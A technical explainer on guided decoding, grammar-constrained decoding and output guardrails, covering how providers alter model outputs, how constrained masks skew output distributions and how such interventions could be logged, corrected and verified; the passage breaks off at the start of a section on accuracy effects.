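# Guided decoding and inference-time guardrails: what they change in a model's output, and how the changes could be recorded and checked

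## How a model's output is produced and where it can be changed

Guided decoding and inference-time guardrails control what a large language model writes without retraining it. Inference means running a model after it has been trained. Guided decoding changes the probabilities of possible next words as the model generates text. An output guardrail is a separate check that can pass, block, cut off, redact, rewrite or reroute a response. Most uses are routine, such as producing output in the strict format another program needs or keeping a bank's chatbot from printing account numbers. With either technique, the user may receive different text from what the model alone would have written, and usually cannot tell how much it differs.

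The provider is the organisation that runs the model and applies these controls, whether or not it built the model. An intervention is any step at serving time that makes the delivered text differ from what the declared sampling method would have produced from the model's own probabilities. How easily anyone can record or check an intervention depends a good deal on where it acts in the process of producing text, so this section describes that process first.

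### From context to the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or spaces from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Its input, called the context, consists of the provider's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents a search step has added, and any part of the answer already generated. The model uses the context to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

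*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates the arithmetic with a customer-service system that has a vocabulary of four tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, and deny the request. The model's layers have condensed the context into a list of numbers, here (1.0, 0.5), and each token has its own learned list. The list for looking up the order is (2.0, 1.0). Multiplying the pairs and adding the results gives a logit of 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The model also adds a small learned constant, which is zero for this token. The other three logits are 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

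Logits can be negative and need not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, a setting outside the model. When T = 1, the four exponentials are 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, and dividing each by their total gives 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. These four values are the model distribution, the next-token probabilities before anything else alters them.

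Three settings commonly reshape the probability distribution before a token is chosen. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most probable token, and one above 1 spreads it more evenly. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps more tokens when probability is spread out and fewer when it is concentrated. After either cut, the software rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The table applies each setting separately to the same four logits, and its last row shows a provider banning the most probable token.

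| Setting | Look up order | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, nothing else | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| T = 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.760 | 0.240 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.649 | 0.206 | 0.145 | 0 |
| "Look up order" forbidden | 0 | 0.556 | 0.391 | 0.053 |

The system can then draw a token by laying the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generating a pseudo-random number, and picking the token whose stretch contains that number. In the first row of the table, the number is 0.70, which falls in the second stretch (0.637 to 0.839), so the system escalates the case. Greedy decoding skips the draw and always picks the most probable token. With either method, the system adds the chosen token to the context and the model computes new logits for the next step, so changing one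 token can change everything after it.

The pseudo-random numbers come from a starting value, the seed, so a rerun with the same seed and the same logits repeats the same choices. In practice, the logits vary slightly between runs. Computers round when they add, so a sum can depend on the order of addition, which varies with the hardware and with how many other requests the server is handling.

Temperature and top-p change the output, but under the definition above they are interventions only when they differ from what the provider declared. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking whether a provider ran a model correctly, lists what a full declaration contains: the model's architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the temperature, top-p and top-k, and the seed. Commercial providers declare much less, and callers have been losing control of the settings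 too. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page warns that support for parameters differs by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k a caller sends, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models. Claude Fable 5.1 instead returns an error for a non-default temperature or top-p, according to documentation from LiteLLM, which makes similar connecting software. The error is better for an auditor, because a caller whose setting was ignored gets a normal-looking answer and may record the wrong temperature.

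### Following a request through the server

*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, groups the ways of steering a model at inference into prompting, changes to its internal state, and decoding. A deployed service also chooses which model to use before generation and checks the finished text afterwards.

A service usually chooses the model before generating any text. OpenAI, for example, tells developers that "gpt-5.6" is an alias, so requests for it go to gpt-5.6-sol. Other services may choose a model by load, price or subject, and some switch models based on a draft response.

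Next the provider assembles the context. It typically puts a system prompt (standing instructions) before the user's message and may insert retrieved documents. The model then computes its probabilities from this context as usual, but the user has seen only part of it.

A provider can also change the output from inside the model through activation steering, which *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes as intervening on a model's internal activations without updating its weights. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes, such as the pair (1.0, 0.5) above. If the provider adds (−0.5, 0.5) to that pair, all four logits change and the probabilities become 0.510, 0.207, 0.241 and 0.042. Asking for clarification becomes more likely than escalation, although the provider specified neither token. Real steering changes much longer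 lists of numbers, often at several layers.

Guided decoding acts on the logits. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, processes them in a fixed order. It first removes every token outside an allowed list, if there is one, then removes banned words, applies minimum-length rules, raises or lowers the logits of any specified tokens, and penalises repetition. It then applies temperature and top-k or top-p, and samples a token. Removing a token means setting its logit to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of exactly zero. Constrained decoding removes tokens in the same way, with a new list of permitted tokens at every step.

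Anyone who wants to reproduce a result needs to know the order in which these steps were applied, as well as their settings. If "look up order" is forbidden first and the top two remaining options are then kept, the probability of escalating is 0.587 and the probability of asking is 0.413. If the top two are kept first and "look up order" is then forbidden, escalating is certain because it is the only option left.

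A logits processor is a program that performs one of these adjustments. According to vLLM's *Logits Processors*, it receives a table with one row of logits per request in the current batch and can change some rows and not others. Two customers whose requests share a batch, a model and a machine can therefore get different treatment. Custom processors load when the server starts, so a list of the loaded processors does not establish which of them affected a given answer.

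Some services return log-probabilities alongside the text, but these do not always reveal such changes. By default, vLLM takes them from the model's raw output, before any penalty, ban or temperature is applied. In the example with the forbidden token, the caller would see a probability of 0.637 for "look up order" and 0.202 for the delivered token, "escalate". Ordinary sampling would pick "escalate" about one time in five, so the caller could not tell that a token had been banned. Under greedy decoding, the same numbers would reveal the ban, because the model's most likely token, "look up order", should have been chosen. An operator can set vLLM to report the adjusted values instead.

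Finally, a classifier or pattern-matching filter may check the finished text and pass, replace or withhold it. The caller receives little information about this step. For example, in a sample GPT-5 response that Microsoft publishes, the field for why the answer ended contains "stop" and the log-probabilities field is empty.

| Where it acts | What it changes | Trace the caller gets by default |
|---|---|---|
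| Choice of model | Which weights compute the answer | A model name, as accurate as the provider makes it |
| Prompt | The context, and through it every logit | None in the answer, unless the wording leaks |
| Internal activations | The model's intermediate numbers, and through them every logit | None |
| Logits | The probabilities of particular tokens | None in the text; raw log-probabilities omit the change |
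| Sampler | How many tokens stay eligible, and how evenly | None, unless the service rejects the caller's settings |
| Finished text | The words themselves | Sometimes a stop code or a stock refusal; nothing after a silent rewrite |

### Why the controls come after the model

Prompts and steering act before or during the model's computation. Most other interventions are post-hoc, meaning they work on scores or text the model has already produced. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, inference-time methods are attractive because they need no retraining and carry over to most models of the same general design. A company that rents access to someone else's model cannot change its weights, but it can filter its output. With a downloadable model, it can also work on the logits.

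Developers also constrain decoding because training cannot guarantee a format. Training can make valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, very likely, but a stray bracket remains possible because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Setting the probability of every invalid token to zero during decoding guarantees valid JSON, as long as the output does not reach its length limit before it is complete.

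A provider can edit a prompt or a word list and put the change into effect the same day, for all customers or for one. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, telling the model to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line on April 20. The model's weights and the programming interface (API) that developers use to reach it directly did not change, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). An auditor testing the model through the API that week would therefore have missed the problem.

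So testing the weights alone does not show how the deployed system behaves. The best-documented evidence comes from accidents. In August 2025 a routing fault sent some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a different context length. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. In the same month a compiler bug made the sampling step occasionally drop the most probable token, as in the last row of the four-token table. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the company's evaluations missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated errors. Engineers also could not read many of the affected conversations because of the company's privacy rules. A deliberate policy could have changed the output at the same points, and for weeks the effects of these faults looked to users like random variation.

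Testing the deployed system instead catches more, but it does not locate the cause. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves that output alone cannot show whether a distribution comes from the model's weights or from a change to its logits. If a model assigns probability P to each token, and Q is any target distribution that uses only tokens the model could already produce, adding log(Q/P) to each logit makes the system's output follow Q exactly. A different model with Q built into its weights would produce the same distribution without intervention, so no quantity of output separates the two. The paper is conceptual, and Camargo does not claim that any major provider secretly steers its output. The proof assumes an observer who sees only output, so published weights, log-probabilities or access to the server can distinguish them.

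### Logs, disclosures and verifiable records

If the output can't show what happened, finding out requires a record. A log is a record that the provider keeps and could alter or leave incomplete. A disclosure is a statement the provider makes to users or the public about what it does or did. Anthropic's two accounts are unusually detailed disclosures. The 2025 account gives the typical top-p setting, 0.99 or 0.999, but readers have to take that figure on trust. A verifiable record is one that someone other than the provider can check without relying on the provider's word, which even an accurate and complete log may not allow.

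Two cryptographic tools help to close the gap. A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short string, the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, a one-character edit gives an unrelated one, and with a sound function, finding a second file with the same hash is computationally infeasible. A provider can therefore publish the hash of a filtering policy while keeping the policy secret, and later show the policy to an auditor, who recomputes the hash to check that it is the same file. A hash published for this purpose is called a commitment. If outsiders could guess the file's contents, the provider has to mix in a secret random number before hashing, or they could hash guesses until one matched. The second tool, a digital signature, ties a message to a signer. The provider signs with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm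 that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. Camargo proposes signing a bundle made up of the hashes of the weights, the intervention policy, the sampler settings and the serving code, together with the time. But a provider can still sign a false statement, or publish the correct hash of a policy file that its server never loaded.

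## How constrained decoding masks tokens and skews whole outputs

A JSON schema is an easy policy to commit to because it is a short file with an exact meaning. But the schema alone does not show how much it changed an answer. Constrained decoding guarantees the format, but it also changes how likely the model is to produce particular valid outputs, sometimes by a large factor. One number per token is enough to measure this change and, given enough outputs, to reverse it. Decoders that build a full mask produce that number as a by-product.

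### From a schema to a list of allowed tokens

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first step with a schema for an object that holds one integer, such as {"x": 5}. Software converts the schema into a finite automaton, a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with the characters that lead from one state to the next. The only arrow out of the start state is labelled with an opening brace. The arrows after it are labelled with the field name in quotation marks, a colon and a digit. After the digit comes either another digit or the closing brace, which leads to an accepting state. A string satisfies the schema if its characters trace a path from the start state to an accepting state.

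A finite automaton has no memory beyond its current state, so it cannot check brackets nested to an arbitrary depth. Engines therefore use a context-free grammar for SQL, programming languages and JSON of unlimited depth. The rules of such a grammar can refer to themselves, so an expression can contain other expressions. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) describes how such a grammar becomes a mask. The engine compiles the grammar into a pushdown automaton, a finite automaton with a stack. When the engine enters a nested rule, it puts a return address on the stack, and when it finishes the rule, it takes the address off and resumes from there.

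During generation, the engine tracks every position in the grammar that the text so far could correspond to. It allows a token if at least one valid string begins with the current text followed by that token. It allows the end-of-text token only if the text is already valid. The mask is the resulting list of allowed and forbidden tokens. The engine applies it by setting the forbidden tokens' logits to minus infinity, as in the ban on "look up order", and updates these positions after the sampler draws a token. Any output that finishes with the end-of-text token is therefore valid.

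Ordinary masking can still produce invalid output when generation reaches the length limit. It checks that some valid completion exists, but not how long it is, so a model can keep opening braces, each of them permitted, until the limit cuts it off. In function-calling tests with a limit of 128 tokens, Dang and colleagues found that about 95% of JSON outputs satisfied the schema under ordinary masking. Their method works backwards from the limit to find which states can still reach an accepting state in the remaining tokens, and forbids any token that leads to any other state. With this method, all outputs satisfied the schema. Generation was 10% slower than with no constraint, compared with 8% slower for ordinary masking. As far as the researchers know, neither the commonly used engines nor OpenAI's API does this.

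Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars describing the same strings produce the same mask at every step, and therefore the same output distribution. But they can require very different amounts of computation. One grammar for arbitrary strings of a's and b's adds letters one at a time and needs a constant amount of work per token. An equivalent grammar builds strings by joining shorter ones, and an engine that keeps every possible parse must do work per token that grows with the square of the string's length. If the hash of a provider's committed grammar file changes, the constraint may still be the same, because someone may have rewritten the grammar for speed.

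### Fitting tokens to the grammar at low cost

Grammars are built from lexemes, such as keywords, numbers and brackets, whose boundaries often differ from those of the model's tokens. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of (bvand s t), an expression in a language for manipulating strings of bits. Suppose the model has written the opening bracket and then the tokens "b" and "v". The engine's parser, which works in whole lexemes, has not advanced since the bracket because no operator is complete yet. Its lexer, which works in characters, has already narrowed the operator to bvand, bvlshr or bvor. The engine can therefore allow a token that starts with "a", "l" or "o" and forbid one that starts with "x". A single token may also span two lexemes, such as a closing quotation mark and a closing brace, and the engine has to advance through both before deciding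 whether to allow it.

An engine that handles the mismatch badly will forbid tokens the model would normally use. The text is still valid, but the model has to produce it with an unfamiliar sequence of tokens. Earlier work that Alpay and Senturk cite found that this can also distort the model's distribution.

Testing the whole vocabulary at every step can also take far longer than running the model. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, using text patterns too complex for a finite automaton. An output took 0.10 seconds to generate with no constraint and 6.91 seconds with a test of every token, using fairly unoptimised Python code.

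The main engines avoid most of this work, each in its own way:

- Outlines compiles the constraint into a finite automaton before generation starts.
- SynCode runs an incremental parser and lexer, and looks up allowed tokens in tables that it has computed in advance.
- XGrammar also computes masks in advance. It splits the vocabulary, keeps its parser stacks in a persistent structure, and does the grammar work while the GPU is busy with the model.
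- llguidance combines an Earley parser, which can handle any context-free grammar, with a trie, a tree in which tokens that begin with the same characters share a branch. If the shared beginning is invalid, the engine can skip the whole branch.

For rules that no engine can compile in advance, Lipkin and colleagues draw a token from the model's distribution and test only that token. If it is invalid, they remove it and draw again. Tokens have the same probabilities as under a full mask, and finding a valid one usually takes two or three tests. In the pattern experiment, the time per output fell from 6.91 seconds to 0.13. Because the engine does not check the remaining tokens, it cannot record which of them were allowed.

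### What the mask changes at one step

Let p(v) be the model's probability for token v, and let Z be the sum of p(v) over all the allowed tokens. Z is the retained mass, the share of the model's probability that survives the mask. The masked distribution is

q(v) = p(v) / Z if v is allowed, and 0 otherwise.

In the four-token customer-service example, when "look up order" is forbidden, the remaining probabilities sum to Z = 0.202 + 0.142 + 0.019 = 0.363. Dividing 0.202 by Z gives 0.556, the probability of escalating in the earlier table. Masking multiplies each allowed token's probability by 1/Z, so the odds between any two allowed tokens don't change at this step.

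A common measure of how far a distribution has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability and averages it over draws from the new distribution. It is zero if nothing has changed. Here the ratio is 1/Z for every token that can occur, so

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) log(q(v) / p(v)) = log(1/Z) = −log Z.

With natural logarithms, the divergence is 1.01 for the customer-service mask, 0.01 for a mask that keeps 99% of the probability, and 4.6 for one that keeps 1%. In the pattern experiment, Lipkin and colleagues found that the divergence was small at most steps, which means that most of the model's probability was already on allowed tokens.

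A decoder with a full mask computes Z by adding up the probabilities of the allowed tokens. An outsider with both the raw and the adjusted log-probabilities could compute Z by dividing the delivered token's raw probability by its adjusted probability (0.202 / 0.556 = 0.363), provided that the mask was the only change. An engine that tests tokens one at a time can only estimate Z. Lipkin and colleagues keep drawing tokens, discarding invalid ones, until they have accepted a second token. If n is the total number of discarded tokens, and ψ is the combined probability of those discarded before the first acceptance, then (1 − ψ) / (n + 1) is a correct estimate of Z on average.

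### Why the whole output is skewed

Masking preserves the odds between allowed tokens at each step, but not the odds between complete valid outputs. Özgü and colleagues explain why with an example adapted from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A model writes strings of five bits and gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. A rule then permits only 17 of them, 00000 and the 16 that start with 1.

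One way to enforce the rule is rejection sampling, in which the model writes freely and the system throws away invalid strings. The result is the model's own distribution conditioned on the rule:

p(x | rule) = p(x) / P(rule) for every valid string x.

P(rule) is the total probability of the valid strings, here 17/32. Each valid string had probability 1/32 before conditioning, so each now has probability (1/32) / (17/32) = 1/17, and the valid strings remain equally likely.

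Masking allows either 0 or 1 as the first bit, because at least one valid string starts with each, and the model picks 0 half of the time. After a 0, the only valid string left is 00000, so the mask forces four more zeros. The probability of 00000 is therefore 1/2, which is 8.5 times its probability under conditioning. The 16 strings that start with 1 share the other half, at 1/32 each.

The error is in the choice of the first bit. To match conditioning, the decoder would have to weight each candidate token by the probability that the model, continuing freely from there, would end up with a valid string. Park and colleagues named this probability the expected future grammaticality. If c(v) stands for its value after token v, the correct next-token probability is

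p(v | context, rule) = p(v) c(v) / Σ_w p(w) c(w).

A model that has written 0 goes on to write four more zeros with probability 1/16, so c(0) = 1/16. After a 1 every continuation is valid, so c(1) = 1. The weights are 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 for 0 and 1/2 × 1 = 16/32 for 1, so the first bit should be 0 with probability 1/17.

Masking treats every c(v) above zero as if it were 1. Alpay and Senturk prove that this leaves the next-token distribution correct at a given step exactly when c(v) is the same for all allowed tokens. Otherwise, the KL divergence between the masked and correct distributions is at most the logarithm of the largest c(v) divided by the smallest. In the five-bit example, that limit is log 16, or 2.77, and the actual divergence is 0.75. Nobody can calculate c(v) exactly for a real model, because that would require the model's probabilities for every possible continuation.

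Trained models show the same effect. Park and colleagues asked Mixtral 8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. When they applied the five-bit rule by masking, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1, because so many runs started with 0 and then had to finish as 00000. Lipkin and colleagues describe a case closer to ordinary prose, in which no word may exceed five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then it has no sensible way to continue.

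### Reversing the skew from recorded values of Z

The skew arises at the first bit, but Z is 1 there, so an auditor who looked only at that step would conclude that the mask had done nothing. The evidence is in the Z values of the later steps. After a 0, the mask removes half of the model's probability at each of the four remaining steps, so the product of the Z values is (1/2)^4 = 1/16. After a 1, it removes nothing, and the product is 1.

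These products are exactly what the correction needs. Each step divides the model's probability by that step's Z, so over a whole output x of n tokens,

q(x) = p(x) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ).

Multiplying q(x) by the product of the Z values therefore gives p(x), the probability the model itself assigned to the output. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, derive this product as a weight and point out that masking already computes every Z value in it.

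| | 00000 | Each string starting with 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with no rule | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| Model conditioned on the rule | 1/17 | 1/17 |
| Masking | 1/2 | 1/32 |
| Product of Z values | 1/16 | 1 |
| Masking × product of Z values | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| The same, rescaled to sum to 1 | 1/17 | 1/17 |

Suppose a log contains 1,000 masked outputs for the same prompt. About 500 are 00000, with a combined weight of 500/16 = 31.25, and the other 500 have a combined weight of 500. The corrected share of 00000 is 31.25 / 531.25, or 1/17. The average weight, 17/32 or about 0.53, is how often the model would have satisfied the rule without the mask.

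The method also works when the model assigns unequal probabilities to tokens. Alpay and Senturk construct a model and a rule that permits only the strings "a" and "ba". Masking produces "ba" 40% of the time, whereas conditioning would produce it 6.25% of the time. The product of the Z values is 0.1 for "a" and 0.01 for "ba", so the conditional probability of "ba" is 0.4 × 0.01 / (0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.0625.

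The record can also be used to calculate how much of the change the rule required. The average of −log(Z₁ × … × Zₙ) over masked outputs is the KL divergence of the masked distribution over whole outputs from the model's own. For the five-bit rule, it is half of log 16, or 1.39. Conditioning satisfies the same rule with a divergence of −log(17/32), or 0.63, which is the minimum for any method. More than half of the divergence from masking was therefore unnecessary.

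A log of Z values would thus let an auditor undo the skew, but only under fairly demanding conditions. The auditor needs many outputs for the same prompt, because the weights are relative and cannot correct a single answer. The decoder must also calculate Z at the sampling temperature, since Z in the customer-service example is 0.363 at a temperature of 1 and 0.547 at a temperature of 2. A top-p or top-k cut after the mask is a bigger problem because it can remove valid outputs altogether, and reweighting cannot restore them. Reweighting also cannot help with greedy decoding, which gives the same output every time for a given prompt.

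Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size, which Loula and colleagues calculate with a standard formula, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. By that formula, the 1,000 five-bit outputs have an effective sample size of about 560. The loss can be much larger, because the number of outputs needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the conditioned and the masked distributions. For long outputs under a tight grammar, a few outputs may have nearly all of the weight, and the corrected estimate will then be poor even if every Z in the log is accurate.

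### Correcting the skew during generation

A provider can also try to avoid the skew. Rejection sampling avoids it entirely but needs 1/P(rule) attempts on average, which is about two for the five-bit rule and impractically many for a strict grammar and a long output. Most research since 2023 has looked for ways to approximate the same distribution with less computation.

**Learning from earlier outputs.** Park and colleagues proposed an algorithm called ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures). It starts as ordinary masking, with every possible c(v) set to 1. After each output, it retraces its path and replaces those values with tighter upper bounds, using the probabilities of the tokens the mask removed. In the five-bit example, one draw of 00000 is enough for the algorithm to work backwards through values of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to 1/16 for the first 0. From then on, it chooses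 0 first with probability 1/17.

Park and colleagues prove that ASAp converges on the conditioned distribution, but real grammars have far more paths, and in tests on Mistral 7B it often converged slowly. They drew 2,000 outputs for each of 36 problems and compared each method's average output probability with the average under the conditioned distribution. Summed over 15 string-manipulation problems, the squared error was 2.26 for masking and 1.24 for ASAp. On 15 bit-vector problems it was 1.85 for masking and 0.80 for ASAp. ASAp did slightly worse than masking on six sentence-parsing problems, at 0.16 against 0.11. On some problems the KL divergence had barely improved after all 2,000 outputs. ASAp would have almost no benefit for a service that answers each prompt once, because its first output for any prompt is produced by ordinary masking.

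**Running several drafts at once.** In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) treated constrained generation as a problem of statistical inference. They adapted sequential Monte Carlo, which applies the Z weights while the text is being written. In the version by Loula and colleagues, the system writes several drafts (particles) in parallel. At each step it extends every draft by one masked token and multiplies the draft's weight by that step's Z. When the weights become too uneven, it draws a new set of drafts from the old one in proportion to weight, so weak drafts tend to disappear and strong ones get copied. A five-bit draft that starts with 0 loses half its weight at every later bit and soon drops out. With enough drafts, the results approach the conditioned distribution.

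With ten drafts, Loula and colleagues got closer to their target distribution than plain masking did on a representative problem from each of four domains, including SQL queries and molecule design. The weights alone improved accuracy only modestly, and Loula and colleagues suggest that the skew may be milder in code-like tasks than in prose. The main drawback is the extra computation needed to run the model on several drafts. In the experiments by Lipkin and colleagues, an SQL query took 0.79 seconds with no constraint, 1.07 seconds with local constraints only, and 5.33 seconds with five weighted drafts. For JSON, the times were 2.37, 3.78 and 10.51 seconds.

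Better choices at each step reduce the number of drafts needed. Dang and colleagues estimate c(v) with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model that they train to imitate the language model. They can calculate exactly the probability that the simpler model will eventually satisfy the rule. Preparing the hidden Markov model took a few hours of GPU time, and generation was then 3.1 to 10.2 times slower per token than with no constraint, depending on the hidden Markov model's size.

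**Learning the correction in advance.** In August 2026, Özgü and colleagues published SHIM, a method that needs less computation. It uses the parser and lexer states that a masking engine already tracks. For each grammar, they had the language model write 1,000 unconstrained outputs and recorded, at every token, the parser state, the lexer state, the token and whether the finished output was valid. They then trained a small model to predict validity from the other three. During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of this prediction to the logit of each allowed token. The prediction estimates c(v), so for the five-bit rule a perfect SHIM would add log(1/16) to the logit of an initial 0 and nothing to that of an initial 1. Training takes at most five minutes per grammar, and the mask still guarantees validity.

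The tests used Mistral 7B and 14 bit-vector grammars. The KL column in the table below averages the published values for the 14 grammars. It measures the divergence from the conditioned distribution to each method's distribution, which is the opposite order to the divergence given by −log Z. The five-bit example would score 0.47 under masking.

| Method | Average KL divergence | Seconds per output |
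|---|---|---|
| Model with no constraint | – | 3.40 |
| Masking (SynCode) | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, 100 outputs per grammar | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, logistic regression on the next token alone | 0.129 | 2.45 |

Plain masking's individual scores ranged from 0.006 to 0.522, so the skew was negligible for some grammars and severe for others, even with the same model and the same kind of task. SHIM with logistic regression was closer to the target than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars. It was also faster, probably because masking sometimes leads the model into a choice that takes many tokens to complete.

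The comparison with ASAp is less fair than it looks, because Özgü and colleagues stopped ASAp at 100 outputs, whereas Park and colleagues had given it 2,000. Özgü and colleagues stopped early because running ASAp to convergence would have taken too long, and its slowness is a real objection. On the full SQL grammar, ASAp needed about 84 minutes to produce one output, while SHIM took three or four seconds. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes a way to sample exactly from the conditioned distribution by pruning whole families of invalid continuations. In a small pilot by Özgü and colleagues, that method rejected 44% to 62% of its attempts.

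SHIM's results on SQL are more mixed. The version with logistic regression beat masking on three of four queries but lost on the only one that joined two tables, with a divergence of 0.375 against 0.251. Parser and lexer states summarise the grammar but omit most of the text's content, so two contexts with the same states can have quite different chances of leading to valid output. Four queries and one 7-billion-parameter model also provide little evidence for how SHIM would perform in a commercial service.

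SHIM changes the odds between allowed tokens, so an auditor can no longer calculate the right weights from Z alone. The auditor can still calculate them from the ratio of raw to adjusted probability for each delivered token, which equals Z under plain masking. If the correction were perfect, the product of these ratios would be the same for every output, such as 17/32 for all 17 strings in the five-bit example. If the products vary widely for the same prompt and rule, some skew remains.

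*GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask unchanged and trains the model with it on, rewarding good complete outputs and penalising drift from the original model. This adapts the model to the constraint but changes its weights, so values of Z recorded afterwards can recover only the retrained model's distribution.

All of these methods assume that a model writes from left to right. Masked diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in a few positions at a time, in any order. In *Twist, Don't Tilt*, Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues (2026) show that whole outputs can still be skewed, even when the decoder takes every valid completion into account at each step. In their example, a three-letter string must consist of any number of a's followed by at least one b. The last letter is already b, and the model fills in the middle letter before the first. The decoder chooses "a" for the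 middle with probability 1/3, when the correct probability is 9/19. The error arises because the decoder relies on the model's current prediction that the first letter is equally likely to be "a" or "b", but once "a" is in the middle, the model raises the probability of an initial "a" to 0.9. Thimmaiah and colleagues correct the error with sequential Monte Carlo, weighting each draft by the ratio of the new estimate of its chance of being valid to the old one.

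## Whether constraining the output lowers accuracy

A skewed output distribution does not necessarily lower accuracy. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether constrained decoding makes models less accurate. Some report that scores fall by more than half under a JSON constraint, while others report that they rise. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they compared. Asking for JSON changes the prompt, and often also how much room the model has to reason and how the scorer finds the answer, so the effects of these changes are easily mistaken for effects of the mask.

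### The 2024 dispute

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared free-form answers with three ways of getting structured ones: a provider's JSON mode, a prompt that only asked for a format, and a two-step method in which the model answers freely and then converts its answer. They tested five models on three reasoning tasks: solving school maths problems (the GSM8K benchmark), tracking shuffled objects, and joining the last letters of four names. On these tasks, JSON mode usually did worst, and the two-step method nearly matched free text. On classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses, JSON mode was competitive and sometimes better.

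"Let Me Speak Freely?" reports that in the last-letter task, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field. A model writes from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the answer cannot improve it. The lower accuracy on this task may therefore come from the order of the fields rather than from the mask.

In November 2024 the company .txt published a reply, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. The company develops the Outlines engine, so it has a commercial interest in the question. Kurt pointed out that the JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 8B told the model to use "the tool" but didn't describe any tool, mention JSON or give a schema, while the free-form prompt spelled out its format. Kurt also objected to the use of a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract the answers. On one set of recorded free-form responses, the score was 35% with a strict text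 pattern, 57% with Claude and 61% with a more flexible pattern.

Kurt found that Llama, given a prompt that showed the schema and a worked example, scored 77% on the last-letter task with the constraint and 73% without it. The constrained scores were also slightly higher on GSM8K (78% against 77%) and shuffled objects (44% against 41%). The last-letter gain is small, about six of the test's 150 questions. The constraint also required an answer of exactly four capital letters, which gave the decoder some information about the solution.

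### Room to reason

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why some constraints must lower accuracy. For example, a model might be asked whether a directed graph contains a path from one point to another. If the grammar permits only "0" or "1", the model has to answer in a single step, in which a model with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed amount of sequential work.

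They prove that if a grammar permits only finitely many outputs, such a model can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by a certain family of constant-depth circuits. The path problem lies outside TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals a larger class, NL, which most theorists doubt. The limit disappears if the grammar lets the model write intermediate steps before the answer. The proof does not cover grammars with infinitely many outputs, such as a schema with a text field of unlimited length. It also concerns what models can compute as inputs grow, so it doesn't predict a score on any particular benchmark.

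Their experiments suggest that most of the accuracy loss came from leaving out the reasoning rather than from masking. On maths problems with symbolic answers, nine models that answered directly scored between 1 point lower and 5 points higher with the constraint than without it. The CRANE method lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only between two markers around each formal expression. Qwen2.5-Math 7B scored 29% under the ordinary constraint, 29% with free reasoning and no constraint, and 38% with CRANE.

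### The mask or the prompt

Two papers from spring 2026 tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, and reached opposite conclusions.

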